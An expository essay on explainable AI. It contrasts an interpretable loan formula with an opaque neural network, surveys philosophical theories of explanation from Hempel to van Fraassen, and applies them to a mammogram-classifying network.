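# What counts as an explanation of an AI model: explainable-by-design models, post-hoc explanations and theories of explanation

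## What does it mean to call an AI model explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. It deals mostly with models that learn from data instead of following rules written by their developers, such as programs that sort mammograms, score borrowers or write text. Broadly, researchers either build a model that people can follow from the start, or apply a separate method afterwards to a model that nobody can follow. They tend to call the result an "explanation" in both cases, although philosophers had been debating what counts as an explanation for decades before anyone trained such models.

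### A small model and an opaque one

A trained model is a mathematical function. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input, f_θ(x) is the prediction and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training fixes using past data. Newton's law of gravitation is a model in the same sense, with the gravitational constant as its parameter. In their view, machine-learned models differ from models like Newton's in their size.

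Take a lender whose model has two inputs, an applicant's income and debt, each measured in some fixed unit:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5

The numbers 2 and −3 are the weights. The lender approves the loan when the score is above zero. An applicant with income 1 and debt 1 scores 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the lender refuses the loan. The lender would have approved it if the applicant had the same debt but an income above 1.25, or the same income but a debt below about 0.83.

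Suppose the lender replaces this formula with a neural network that passes the same two inputs through two layers of a thousand units each. Every unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function (turning negative totals into zero, for instance) and passes on the result. This network has just over a million parameters, and anyone with the file can print them all. But no single parameter gives the effect of debt, as −3 did in the formula, because that effect now runs through a thousand units and depends on income. Beisbart and Räz (2022) identify the same difficulty in *Philosophy of science at sea*. Scientists who know every parameter, they write, still cannot easily map the activity of the neurons onto features they recognise in the data. Networks in everyday use are far larger. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse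 circuits* (2025) describes models with billions of weights, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to serve many functions.

Secrecy is a different obstacle to understanding a model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. If the lender hid its three parameters, the formula would be a black box to the applicant. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, but people still couldn't follow the million-parameter network if they could see every parameter. "Opaque model" means a model like that network. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes opacity relative to the person, who may be a developer, an expert in the field of application or a member of the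 public.

### Explaining, understanding, justifying, predicting

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, by the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), divides an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. In the loan case, the explanandum is that the model refused an applicant with income 1 and debt 1. The explanans consists of the formula, the threshold at zero and the two inputs, from which anyone can derive the refusal.

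AI researchers use the terms "explanandum" and "explanans" more loosely. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) uses "explanans" for the output and "explanation" for the process that produces it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) adopts the same vocabulary. In its example of an image classifier, the explanandum is the network's classification of a picture, the explanation is an algorithm that scores parts of the picture, and the explanans is the resulting heatmap. Nobody can deduce the classification from the heatmap, so the heatmap would fail the test that the loan formula passes. Whether it explains the classification in some other sense depends on the theory of explanation one holds.

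Understanding is separate from explanation because it is something a person has. A loan officer who reads the formula sees immediately that paying off a unit of debt helps more than earning an extra unit of income. An applicant unfamiliar with weighted sums can read the same formula and not understand it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) base their account in *What is Interpretability?* on this distinction. They argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complicated it gets, whereas understanding varies between readers and declines as complexity grows. They also argue that one can explain things one does not understand, but not the reverse. Philosophers who tie explanation to its audience reject such a sharp separation.

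The same gap has come up in European law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit automatically. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the person affected must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Merely handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. The refused loan applicant would then be told about the 1.25 and the 0.83, but might never see the formula.

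An applicant who understands the refusal perfectly may still object to it. They may ask why a unit of debt should weigh 3 and not 2, or whether the lender should be using debt at all. They are then asking for a justification, whereas the arithmetic shows only how the score came to −0.5, not whether −0.5 was a good ground for refusal. Beisbart and Räz suspect that the legal "right to explanation" is aimed at justification, since people affected by a decision want to know the reasons that support it. They add that giving those reasons still takes some explanation of the decision. American credit rules, at least in their wording, stay closer to explanation, so a lender could comply in full with a formula that nobody would defend. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the regulation, under which a creditor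 must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored".

Being able to predict a model's decision seems different from being able to explain it. A clerk who has noticed that a lender turns down nearly everyone from one part of town could correctly predict a refusal without knowing that the lender's model contains a debt term. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that an explanation and a scientific prediction have the same logical form and differ in whether the outcome is already known when someone derives it. But they meant predictions derived from general laws, which the clerk does not have. The distinction matters for AI because some researchers use prediction as the test of interpretability. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a definition on which a model is interpretable if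 a well-informed person could consistently predict what it will do. The clerk might pass that test if local knowledge counts as being well informed.

### By design or after the fact

A model is explainable by design when its makers constrain its structure, before or during training, so that people can follow it. The loan formula qualifies because it only adds up two weighted inputs. Rudin, the best-known advocate of such models for high-stakes decisions, mentions several possible constraints. A model may use only a few variables, add up separate contributions, or be monotonic, which for a lender could mean that more debt never raises a score. She declines to give a single definition because what people can follow varies by domain. In her view, these models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute.

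A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces after training. Of the many such methods, four matter most for what follows. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one, either everywhere or near one input. A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to an output, so that (counting from zero) income contributed +2 and debt −3 to the refused applicant's result. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the figure of 1.25 for income. A circuit is a small group of a network's internal connections that is enough to produce some behaviour, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

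The last example, from OpenAI, combines both approaches. The researchers built in a constraint by forcing the vast majority of a language model's weights to zero during training. They still had to prune the trained model, task by task, to find the part responsible for each behaviour. But Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

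Anyone can check an attribution or a counterfactual for the loan formula against the real calculation. That check is hard for an opaque network, which is why so much of the literature is about faithfulness, meaning how well an account of a model matches what the model does. An account can match a model's outputs or the computation behind them, and Rudin gives an example in which a surrogate matches the outputs but not the computation. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but don't explicitly use race. Race correlates with both in the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that mentions race. A defendant could then be told that race was the reason, when the model had never received that information. Rudin would rather call such surrogates summaries of predictions,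 or trends, than explanations.

Faithfulness alone is not enough either. The statement "the model considered your income and your debt" is faithful but almost useless to the refused applicant. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an explanation usually has to be faithful, but that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to give any insight.

### Two words without a settled use

"Explainable" and "interpretable" have no fixed technical meanings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors explicitly distinguish the terms while others use them interchangeably. Practitioners' usage varies too. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 out of 15 participants tied interpretability to a model's inner workings. Participants treated explainability as the broader term, including those willing to use the two interchangeably.

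Authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability do so in different ways. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns its scientific content. In the loan model, reading off that debt carries a weight of −3 is interpretation. Connecting that weight with what economists know about indebted borrowers would be explanation. Interpretation comes first because one has to find a component before relating it to anything else.

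The definitions in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, are nearly the reverse. Explainability concerns the mechanism by which the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose. Under these definitions, the −3 belongs to explainability. Broniatowski, whose report for the agency sets out the reasoning, illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

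Rudin uses the words differently, for the two practices described above. She calls a model interpretable if somebody has constrained its form, and by "explainable" machine learning she means fitting a second model to a black box. On her usage, the loan formula is interpretable and does not need explainability. Her usage conflicts with the physicists' on more than wording. Gambhir and colleagues hold that models which are explainable but not interpretable do not, in general, exist. In Rudin's vocabulary, every opaque model with a post-hoc explanation fits that description, and such models make up a large part of the field.

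Beisbart and Räz would treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and define both through understanding, though they remark that the labels are not what matters. That seems right, as long as readers check what each author means before comparing claims. Authors are much more consistent in distinguishing between building a model that people can follow and analysing a model afterwards than in using either word. Gambhir and colleagues also make this distinction, using the terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc", although they disagree with Rudin about nearly all the other terms.

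### What is at issue

Researchers have kept working on explainability without agreeing on what it means. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as containing any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The classification is rough (it agreed with the researchers' own reading in 88% of a sample of 25 answers), but an error of that size would not account for the difference between the two figures. In a companion survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said one difficulty was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

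Whether building models that people can follow, or accounting for opaque ones afterwards, produces explanations at all depends on the standard used and on what is being explained. The standards already mentioned are deducing the output, making a person understand it and matching the model's computation, and a heatmap or a formula can meet one without meeting the others. The question "Why was the loan refused?" could mean why this applicant scored −0.5, why the lender refuses the people it refuses, how training arrived at a weight of −3, or why people in debt fail to repay. The formula fully answers the first of these but gives the applicant no information about the last.

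## What do philosophers say an explanation is?

The lender's formula answered one question about the refused loan because anyone could deduce the refusal from it. The modern debate about explanation began with a theory that was also based on deduction. Most rival theories grew out of counterexamples to it, including deductions that don't explain anything and explanations from which the event can't be deduced. A few of these examples, involving a flagpole, table salt and a mayor with syphilis, recur in nearly every discussion.

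### Deduction from laws

If someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then climbs. Hempel and Oppenheim explained this with two kinds of statement. Some describe particular facts: the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is now in hot water. Others are general laws: glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury expands much more, and glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands and rises. Taken together, the statements entail both movements. The general form is

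C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
therefore E (the explanandum).

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, after "nomos", the Greek word for law. It sets four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and consist of true sentences. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, instead of requiring it to be true. But then an account could be a correct explanation for a time and stop being one when new evidence arrived. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct. Laws can be explained in the same way, as when physicists derive Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth.

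Now take a flagpole 10 metres high on level ground, with the sun 45° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle, in which

tan(elevation of the sun) = height of pole ÷ length of shadow.

The tangent of 45° is 1, so the shadow is 10 ÷ 1 = 10 metres long. This deduction meets all four conditions and seems to explain the length of the shadow. But the equation can be solved for any of its three quantities. Someone who measures the shadow at 10 metres can deduce that the pole is 10 × 1 = 10 metres high, and that deduction also meets the four conditions. Yet the pole is that high because somebody made it so, not because of its shadow. Someone who knows both lengths can even deduce that the sun stands at 45°, although the pole and its shadow don't explain the sun's position. Van Fraassen (1980)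 remarks in *The Scientific Image* that the shadow could at most explain how we came to know the pole's height.

Irrelevant facts are also a problem. Suppose a magician casts a spell over some table salt and drops the salt into water, where it dissolves. All salt dissolves in water, so all hexed salt does too. From that generalisation, and the fact that this sample was hexed salt in water, one can deduce that it dissolved. The spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, but the deduction uses the generalisation, so the second condition does not exclude it. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, traces the example to the philosopher Henry Kyburg.

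To exclude "all hexed salt dissolves" on the grounds that it is not a proper law, the account needs a way to tell laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true, such as "no emerald has a mass greater than 1,000 kilograms". Hempel admitted that he had none that satisfied him. Hempel and Oppenheim also noticed a problem with explaining one law by another. Anyone can deduce a law from the conjunction of that law with some other law, but the deduction is worthless as an explanation. The account could require the explaining laws to be more fundamental, but it does not define "more fundamental".

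Other critics doubted that explanations need laws at all. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of a history of the subject, retells an example from Michael Scriven. Someone explains that a car's radiator burst because its owner left the car outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. Hempel would say that this leaves out an obvious law about freezing water, but Scriven thought the explanation was complete without it. In his view, the law can be used to justify the explanation if someone doubts it, just as a rule of logic can be used to defend an argument without being one of its premises.

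### Making the outcome probable

Many scientific generalisations hold in most cases but not all. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, made the first serious attempt to account for explanations that use them, and improved on it in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). In his inductive-statistical account, the explanans makes the explanandum highly probable but does not entail it. Suppose nearly everyone with a streptococcal infection who takes penicillin recovers, and Jones had such an infection, took penicillin and recovered. The statistical law, together with Jones's infection and treatment, gives good grounds for expecting the recovery.

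New information can undermine a statistical argument even if its premises are true, which cannot happen to a deduction. If Jones had a strain that resists penicillin, a second argument with true premises makes it highly probable that Jones would not recover, because nearly everyone in Jones's position fails to recover. Hempel therefore required the explanation to use the narrowest relevant class to which the case is known to belong. This made statistical explanation relative to what people know at the time, which Hempel and Oppenheim had ruled out for deductive explanations by requiring true premises.

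The requirement of high probability caused the most trouble. Paresis is a disease that only people with latent, untreated syphilis develop, and only a small percentage of them do. If a patient develops it, the doctor will explain that he had untreated syphilis, even though paresis was unlikely given the syphilis. Radioactive decay is a more difficult case, because it is harder to argue that science will some day find the missing factors. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so a small enough sample will very probably emit nothing in the next second. If it does emit something, physicists explain the event by the structure of the uranium atom, and most of them do not think there is a further factor to find.

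High probability is not sufficient either. Nearly all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, and nearly all clear up within a week anyway. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills will certainly avoid pregnancy. Salmon, who used both examples, proposed in the early 1970s that an explanatory factor must change the probability of the outcome, by however little. For a factor A and an outcome E among cases of kind C, the requirement is that

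P(E | C and A) ≠ P(E | C).

Vitamin C, the pills and the magician's spell all fail the requirement because the two probabilities are equal. Syphilis meets it because it raises the probability of paresis above that in the general population. But if A makes E more probable, then E also makes A more probable, while an explanation runs only one way. The requirement therefore doesn't rule out explaining a pole's height by the length of its shadow.

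### Tracing causes

An obvious way to break the symmetry is to appeal to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Hempel had avoided relying on causation because, as David Hume argued, we observe that one kind of event regularly follows another but not anything that makes it follow. Empiricists therefore wanted to define causes by laws and not the other way round. In later work, above all *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Salmon tried to describe causation in terms an empiricist could accept.

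Salmon's causal-mechanical account holds that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process keeps its characteristics over time and can carry a mark. If a moving car gets a dent, for example, the dent travels with it. The car's shadow is not a causal process, because it regains its shape after passing over a rock that distorts it. A causal interaction is a meeting of two processes that leaves a lasting change in them, such as a collision between two cars. Two shadows that cross don't interact in this sense, because neither is changed afterward. Salmon later replaced marks with the exchange of conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. On this account, a flagpole's height helps explain the length of its shadow, because the pole blocks some of the sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. The shadow doesn't explain the pole's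 height, because no causal process runs from the shadow to the height.

Tracing the causal processes behind an event does not by itself show which features of those processes explain it. Christopher Hitchcock raised this kind of objection in 1995. When a cue ball smeared with blue chalk knocks another ball into a pocket, it carries both momentum and chalk into the collision, and some of the chalk may rub off. Only the momentum explains why the other ball moved, but the chalk mark also travelled along a causal process and took part in an interaction.

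Kitcher thought that causal accounts handled the flagpole and the mayor well, but he doubted that an explanation always needs causes. In one of his examples, a party trick, someone seems to knot a telephone cord around a pair of scissors, and a victim who doesn't make the right twist at the start can struggle for hours to free them. The explanation of the failure is the topological fact that only certain sequences of movements can free the scissors, rather than a description of every movement that tangled the cord further. His other example is a city where, over a century, about 1.04 boys were born for every girl. The full causal history would include every conception and pregnancy. He thought the better explanation was that natural selection keeps the sexes about equal in number at reproductive age, and more males than females die before reaching it.

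Pure mathematics has no causes, but mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only show it is true. By the end of the eighteenth century, they could solve all polynomial equations up to the fourth degree using separate tricks. Lagrange wanted to know why the tricks worked, and Galois's theory eventually gave a single criterion that covered all four degrees.

### Deriving more from fewer patterns

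Galois's achievement suggests a different idea of explanation, that we understand more when we see that many facts have the same source. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science explains by reducing the number of facts that people must accept without explanation. Such facts proved hard to count, partly because two laws joined with "and" can be called a single law. Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead.

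An argument pattern is a derivation with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a statement of which lines are premises and which follow from others. Kitcher's main examples come from genetics. In the simplest pattern, a trait depends on two variants of a gene, A and a, and A is dominant, so only organisms with at least one A have the trait. Each parent passes on one of its two copies, each with probability ½. If both parents are Aa, the offspring are AA with probability ¼, Aa with probability ½ and aa with probability ¼, so we should expect three with the trait for every one without it. A geneticist can fill the same blanks with other genes, traits and family trees to derive many other ratios.

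On this account, an explanation is a derivation that belongs to the best overall organisation of what a scientific community believes. The best organisation yields as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, and the patterns must be strict enough that derivations sharing a pattern are similar. We therefore cannot judge a derivation on its own. For example, chemists already have a pattern that derives the dissolving of salt from its molecular structure, and it works for both hexed and unhexed salt. Replacing it with a pattern about spells would leave unhexed salt unaccounted for, and keeping both would mean using more patterns than necessary.

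Kitcher deals with the flagpole in the same way. We explain the sizes of things, from towers to organisms, by how they originated and what has happened to them since. A pattern that derived sizes from shadows would not cover objects in the dark. One could extend it to use the shadow an object would cast if it were lit. But then transparent objects would have to be painted, a star's own light would have to be blocked, and an embryo's gut would have to be cut out and unrolled. Kitcher replies that a pattern based on such a list of "dispositions" is really many patterns.

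This reverses the order of Salmon's account. For Kitcher, people learn to regard the shadow as dependent on the pole because the derivations that best unify their beliefs run in that direction. Critics find this hard to accept, since the pole would block the light however anyone organised their beliefs. Eric Barnes raised a more specific difficulty in 1992. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' positions next year or last year from their positions today. The backward pattern of derivation is as general and strict as the forward one, but today's positions do not explain last year's.

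### What would have changed

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) returns to causes but does not require tracing a process. On his interventionist account, X is a cause of Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changed X would also change Y. An intervention sets the value of X independently of whatever normally determines it, affects Y only through X, if at all, and does not coincide with a separate cause of Y. A good explanation shows how the thing being explained would have been different if the factors cited to explain it had been different.

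Sawing the 10-metre pole down to 6 metres shortens the shadow to 6 metres. If the pole stays at 10 metres but the sun sinks to 30°, the shadow grows to about 17.3 metres. One could intervene on the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end, which might shorten it to 7 metres but would leave the pole at 10. Sawing the pole also changes the shadow, but it is not an intervention on the shadow because it changes the pole's height directly. Without that restriction, the account would be no better than correlation at showing whether the pole's height explains the shadow's length or the reverse.

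Woodward's account also fits our judgments about the other cases. The salt dissolves with or without the spell, so the spell doesn't explain why it dissolves. The mayor would not have developed paresis if he had been treated for syphilis, so his untreated syphilis explains the paresis, even though the paresis was improbable. The account doesn't require universal laws either. The stretch of a spring depends on the weight hanging from it, and this relationship supports explanations even though it breaks down when the weight is too great. It must only continue to hold under some interventions on the weight.

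Woodward accepts that his account cannot reduce causation to something else, because its definition of an intervention mentions causes. One can still use knowledge of other causal relationships to learn whether a particular X causes a particular Y, as experimenters do. Interventions that nobody could carry out are a harder problem. The moon's gravity explains the tides, but nobody can move the moon, so Woodward has to allow interventions that are possible only in principle. Even that does not cover mathematics, because no intervention could make a theorem false and show what would then follow. For these cases, some philosophers keep the idea that explanations describe dependence but drop the requirement of interventions.

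### Parts and what they do

In many biological papers, an explanation is a description of a mechanism. It tells a biologist how X changes Y, which they can't learn just from knowing that Y would change with X. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one neuron signals to another, the first releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second. This changes the second cell's voltage. The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Their organisation matters too, since the neurons must be close together and the steps must happen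 in order.

In a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, the arrows are the activities. A biologist who cannot say what an arrow stands for has a gap in the explanation, even if C regularly follows B. This is one reason Machamer and colleagues were not satisfied with Salmon's processes and interactions. Some interactions in fundamental physics might consist only of an exchange of conserved quantities, but describing such an exchange captures little of what neurobiologists know about how a receptor works. Machamer and colleagues also thought that universal laws had few applications in their two chosen fields, neurobiology and molecular biology. Ohm's law describes part of neurotransmission, but no comparable law describes how proteins bind to DNA.

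William Bechtel, another of the philosophers known as the new mechanists, describes a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, their operations and their organisation. The wording differs, but the requirements are similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanists have mostly described how scientists use the term "mechanism" rather than trying to state necessary and sufficient conditions for being one.

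Franklin-Hall (2016) criticises that looseness in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*. Mechanists agree that a good explanation must represent causal relations, divide the system into the right parts and describe it at the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall argues that they have not said enough about any of these requirements to separate good explanations from bad ones. For example, one could divide a brain into cubes a millimetre wide and describe everything each cube does to its neighbours. The description would include parts, activities and organisation, but it would not explain memory. Mechanists would agree that the cubes are the wrong parts, but they need a principle that rules them out.

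### Answers to questions

Perhaps the right parts and the right level depend on what somebody wants to know. Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that the same sentence can express different why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" may answer the third question but not the second, since another fruit would also have fed him.

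Van Fraassen therefore represents a why-question with three parts, ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the statement the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives with which the asker compares P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. The asker assumes that P is true, that the other members of X are false and that at least one true statement is relevant in the way R requires. If either of the first two assumptions is wrong, as when someone asks why a dog barked and it was silent, the question has no answer and one should correct the asker.

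The contrast class resolves most of the puzzle about the mayor. His untreated syphilis is a good answer if his mother asks why he has paresis and his brothers do not. But it does not explain why he is the only member of his country club with paresis if every member has had untreated syphilis.

Relevance also depends on context. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that guests are coming. If the two of them are rewiring the house, he may want to know whether current is reaching the bulb through the switch. Van Fraassen thought context could even reverse the explanation in the flagpole example. In a short story, he imagines a tower that casts its shadow over a French nobleman's terrace. The nobleman says he made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. A maid says he murdered a woman he loved and vowed that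 at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the shadow's length helps explain the tower's height.

The story has not persuaded many critics. Kitcher points out that the shadow is informative in the story only because it reveals the builder's plan. The plan explains the height, but the original problem was why the actual shadow, together with the sun's elevation and the laws of light, does not explain it. His more damaging objection is that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation R. This means that any true statement can explain any other. For example, let A be "Paris is the capital of France" and B be "the flagpole is 10 metres high". If the contrast class contains B and its denial, and R holds only between A and the pair consisting of the topic B and that contrast class, then A answers the question "Why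 B?" On van Fraassen's account, the fact that Paris is the capital of France would then explain why the flagpole is 10 metres high. Kitcher and Salmon jointly argue that van Fraassen must either accept that anything explains anything or limit what counts as relevant. If he limits it, he must admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the phenomena, which his empiricism denies.

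Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) begins with the act of explaining. On his account, a person explains something by saying or writing words with the intention of making it understandable to an audience, by giving what they believe is a correct answer to a question. "The pole is 10 metres high" might therefore be an explanation of a shadow or a warning to a crane driver, depending on what the speaker intends. Achinstein was building on work by Sylvain Bromberger, who, as Salmon describes it, contrasted asking for the height of Mount Kilimanjaro with asking why kettles hum just before they boil. Someone who does not know the height can still list possible answers, including the correct one, whereas someone puzzled by the kettle may be unable to think of any answer that they cannot immediately reject. An explanation resolves that predicament.

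Achinstein still needs a separate standard for good explanations, because a speaker can sincerely intend to make something understandable and be wrong about it. Experiments can also help establish what satisfies an audience, and psychologists have run many.

### Things or representations?

The accounts also disagree about what sort of thing an explanation is. Hempel held that an explanation is an argument, made up of sentences. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, contrasts this epistemic conception with two others. On the modal conception, an explanation shows that what happened had to happen. Salmon thought this untenable because it seems to allow only deductive explanations, while physics strongly suggests that some events are not determined. On the ontic conception, which Salmon favoured, explaining an event means showing its place in the causal structure of the world.

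Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms*, later defended a stronger version, in which an explanation, in the primary sense, is the causal structure itself. The explanation of the flagpole's shadow would then be the sun, the pole and the blocked light, and it would have existed before anyone knew trigonometry. People talk this way when they say a disease has an explanation that nobody has found. The view also makes sense of why deducing the pole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height. The premises are true and the logic is valid, so the deduction must fail because the shadow doesn't produce the pole's height.

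Bechtel takes the opposite side, arguing that a mechanism in a cell explains something only once somebody represents it, because explaining is something people do to make the world intelligible. Explanations also have properties that neurons lack, such as being true or false, or too detailed or too vague. Van Fraassen makes a related argument. An omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the facts but would never ask a why-question, so it would have no explanations in the sense that we do.

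Ordinary usage does not settle what the word "explanation" refers to, since van Fraassen notes that someone who exclaims "There is the explanation!" may be pointing to a fact, a theory or an object. Phyllis Illari argued in 2013 that a good mechanistic explanation must both describe the world's causal structure and make it intelligible. Her view seems the most useful way to approach the dispute. The word can refer to the mechanism or to its description, as long as the writer says which. Philosophers still disagree about the standards an explanation must meet, especially whether it must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim would not count a deduction from false laws as an explanation. Van Fraassen says without hesitation that Newton explained the tides, although Newton's theory is not correct. Scientists also often explain things with models they know are partly false.

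### Five tests

The accounts supply five tests for any proposed explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer passes all of them. The laws of expansion and the facts about the tube entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. If the glass did not expand, the mercury would not drop first. The glass, the heat and the mercury each do something at a definite stage. The same laws also explain why rails buckle and why lids come loose under a hot tap. And the mercury dropped first, rather than rising at once, because the glass warmed before the mercury did.

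| Test | What it asks | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Do laws and particular facts entail the explanandum, or at least make it highly probable? | The mayor's paresis, explained by untreated syphilis |
| Dependence under intervention | Would an intervention on what the explanans describes change the explanandum? | The pole's height, explained by its shadow |
| Parts and activities | Which parts do what, in what order, and are there gaps? | The tangled telephone cord, explained by topology |
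| Unification | Does the same pattern of argument account for many other facts? | The dissolving salt, explained by the spell |
| Fit to the question | Does the answer favour the topic over the alternatives that the asker has in mind? | Adam's choice of the apple over other fruit, explained by hunger |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. Most people would still accept the explanations of the mayor's paresis and the tangled cord, so an explanation doesn't always need a derivation or a list of parts. Almost nobody would accept the explanations that cite the shadow or the spell. Hunger becomes an acceptable explanation when the question is why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back.

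## Does a neural network's output already have an explanation?

Deducing a refusal from the lender's formula takes one line of arithmetic. Deducing it from the million-parameter network takes about a million multiplications, but it is still a deduction. On this basis, Erasmus and colleagues argue that philosophers' standard accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they apply to other things scientists study, and that people who call networks unexplainable are complaining about something else.

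Erasmus and colleagues were responding to a worry about medical AI. The most accurate models tend to be the most complex, and complex models are thought to be less explainable. If doctors need an explanation to judge whether a model deserves trust, they will find it harder to judge the more accurate models. That conclusion is odd, because accuracy ought to count in a model's favour. Erasmus and colleagues avoid it by denying that complexity makes anything less explainable.

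### Adding detail to an explanation

"What is Interpretability?" argues that an explanation is still an explanation however much detail someone adds to it, and calls this the indefeasibility thesis. The paper defends the thesis for Hempel's deductive and statistical accounts, Salmon's causal-mechanical account and the new mechanists' account.

Suppose a steel bearing moves across a table because someone brings a magnet near it. A short explanation cites the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones that together entail it, and add the distance to the magnet and the friction of the table. The longer explanation is harder to understand, but the movement still follows from laws and facts. Likewise, a causal process is still a causal process when described in more detail, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

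The argument is weaker for statistical explanations, because an extra fact can change how probable the outcome is. Erasmus and colleagues accept this but hold that the explanation only becomes less successful. Hempel's condition was stricter, since he required the explanans to make the outcome highly probable. Once we add the fact that Jones's infection resisted penicillin, his recovery is no longer probable, so by Hempel's standard the enlarged explanans no longer explains it. The thesis can survive this case, because the problem is the content of the added premise rather than the extra length. Still, we can't assume that adding relevant detail to a statistical explanation is harmless.

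### One mammogram, four explanations

Their main example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density, which is a risk factor for cancer. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. It has 17 convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and a final layer that gives each category a probability. The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. Its classifications matched expert assessments on 77% of the test images, and on 90% when the hospital tried the network in its clinic.

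Suppose a neural network classifies a mammogram as dense. A deductive explanation lists every weight, the connections between the units, the number that represents each pixel, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. These premises entail that the output is "dense".

The statistical explanation accounts for the network's high rate of agreement with experts, not its verdict on this mammogram. Erasmus and colleagues treat details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the set of mammograms as the particular facts. Together, these are supposed to make accurate outputs probable.

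A causal-mechanical explanation traces the image through the layers, treating each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. The mechanistic explanation is similar. Its entities are the units and layers, and its activity is signalling. It starts with a trained network that has an image loaded and ends when the network has produced a category. One could continue down to the electronics, but Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to do so unless the hardware turns out to affect the classification.

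They offer these as sketches of texts that a researcher could write out in full, and do not rely on Craver's view that the mechanism itself is the explanation. On that view, every network would have an explanation simply because it exists, and they doubt that anyone who asks for explainable AI is asking for that.

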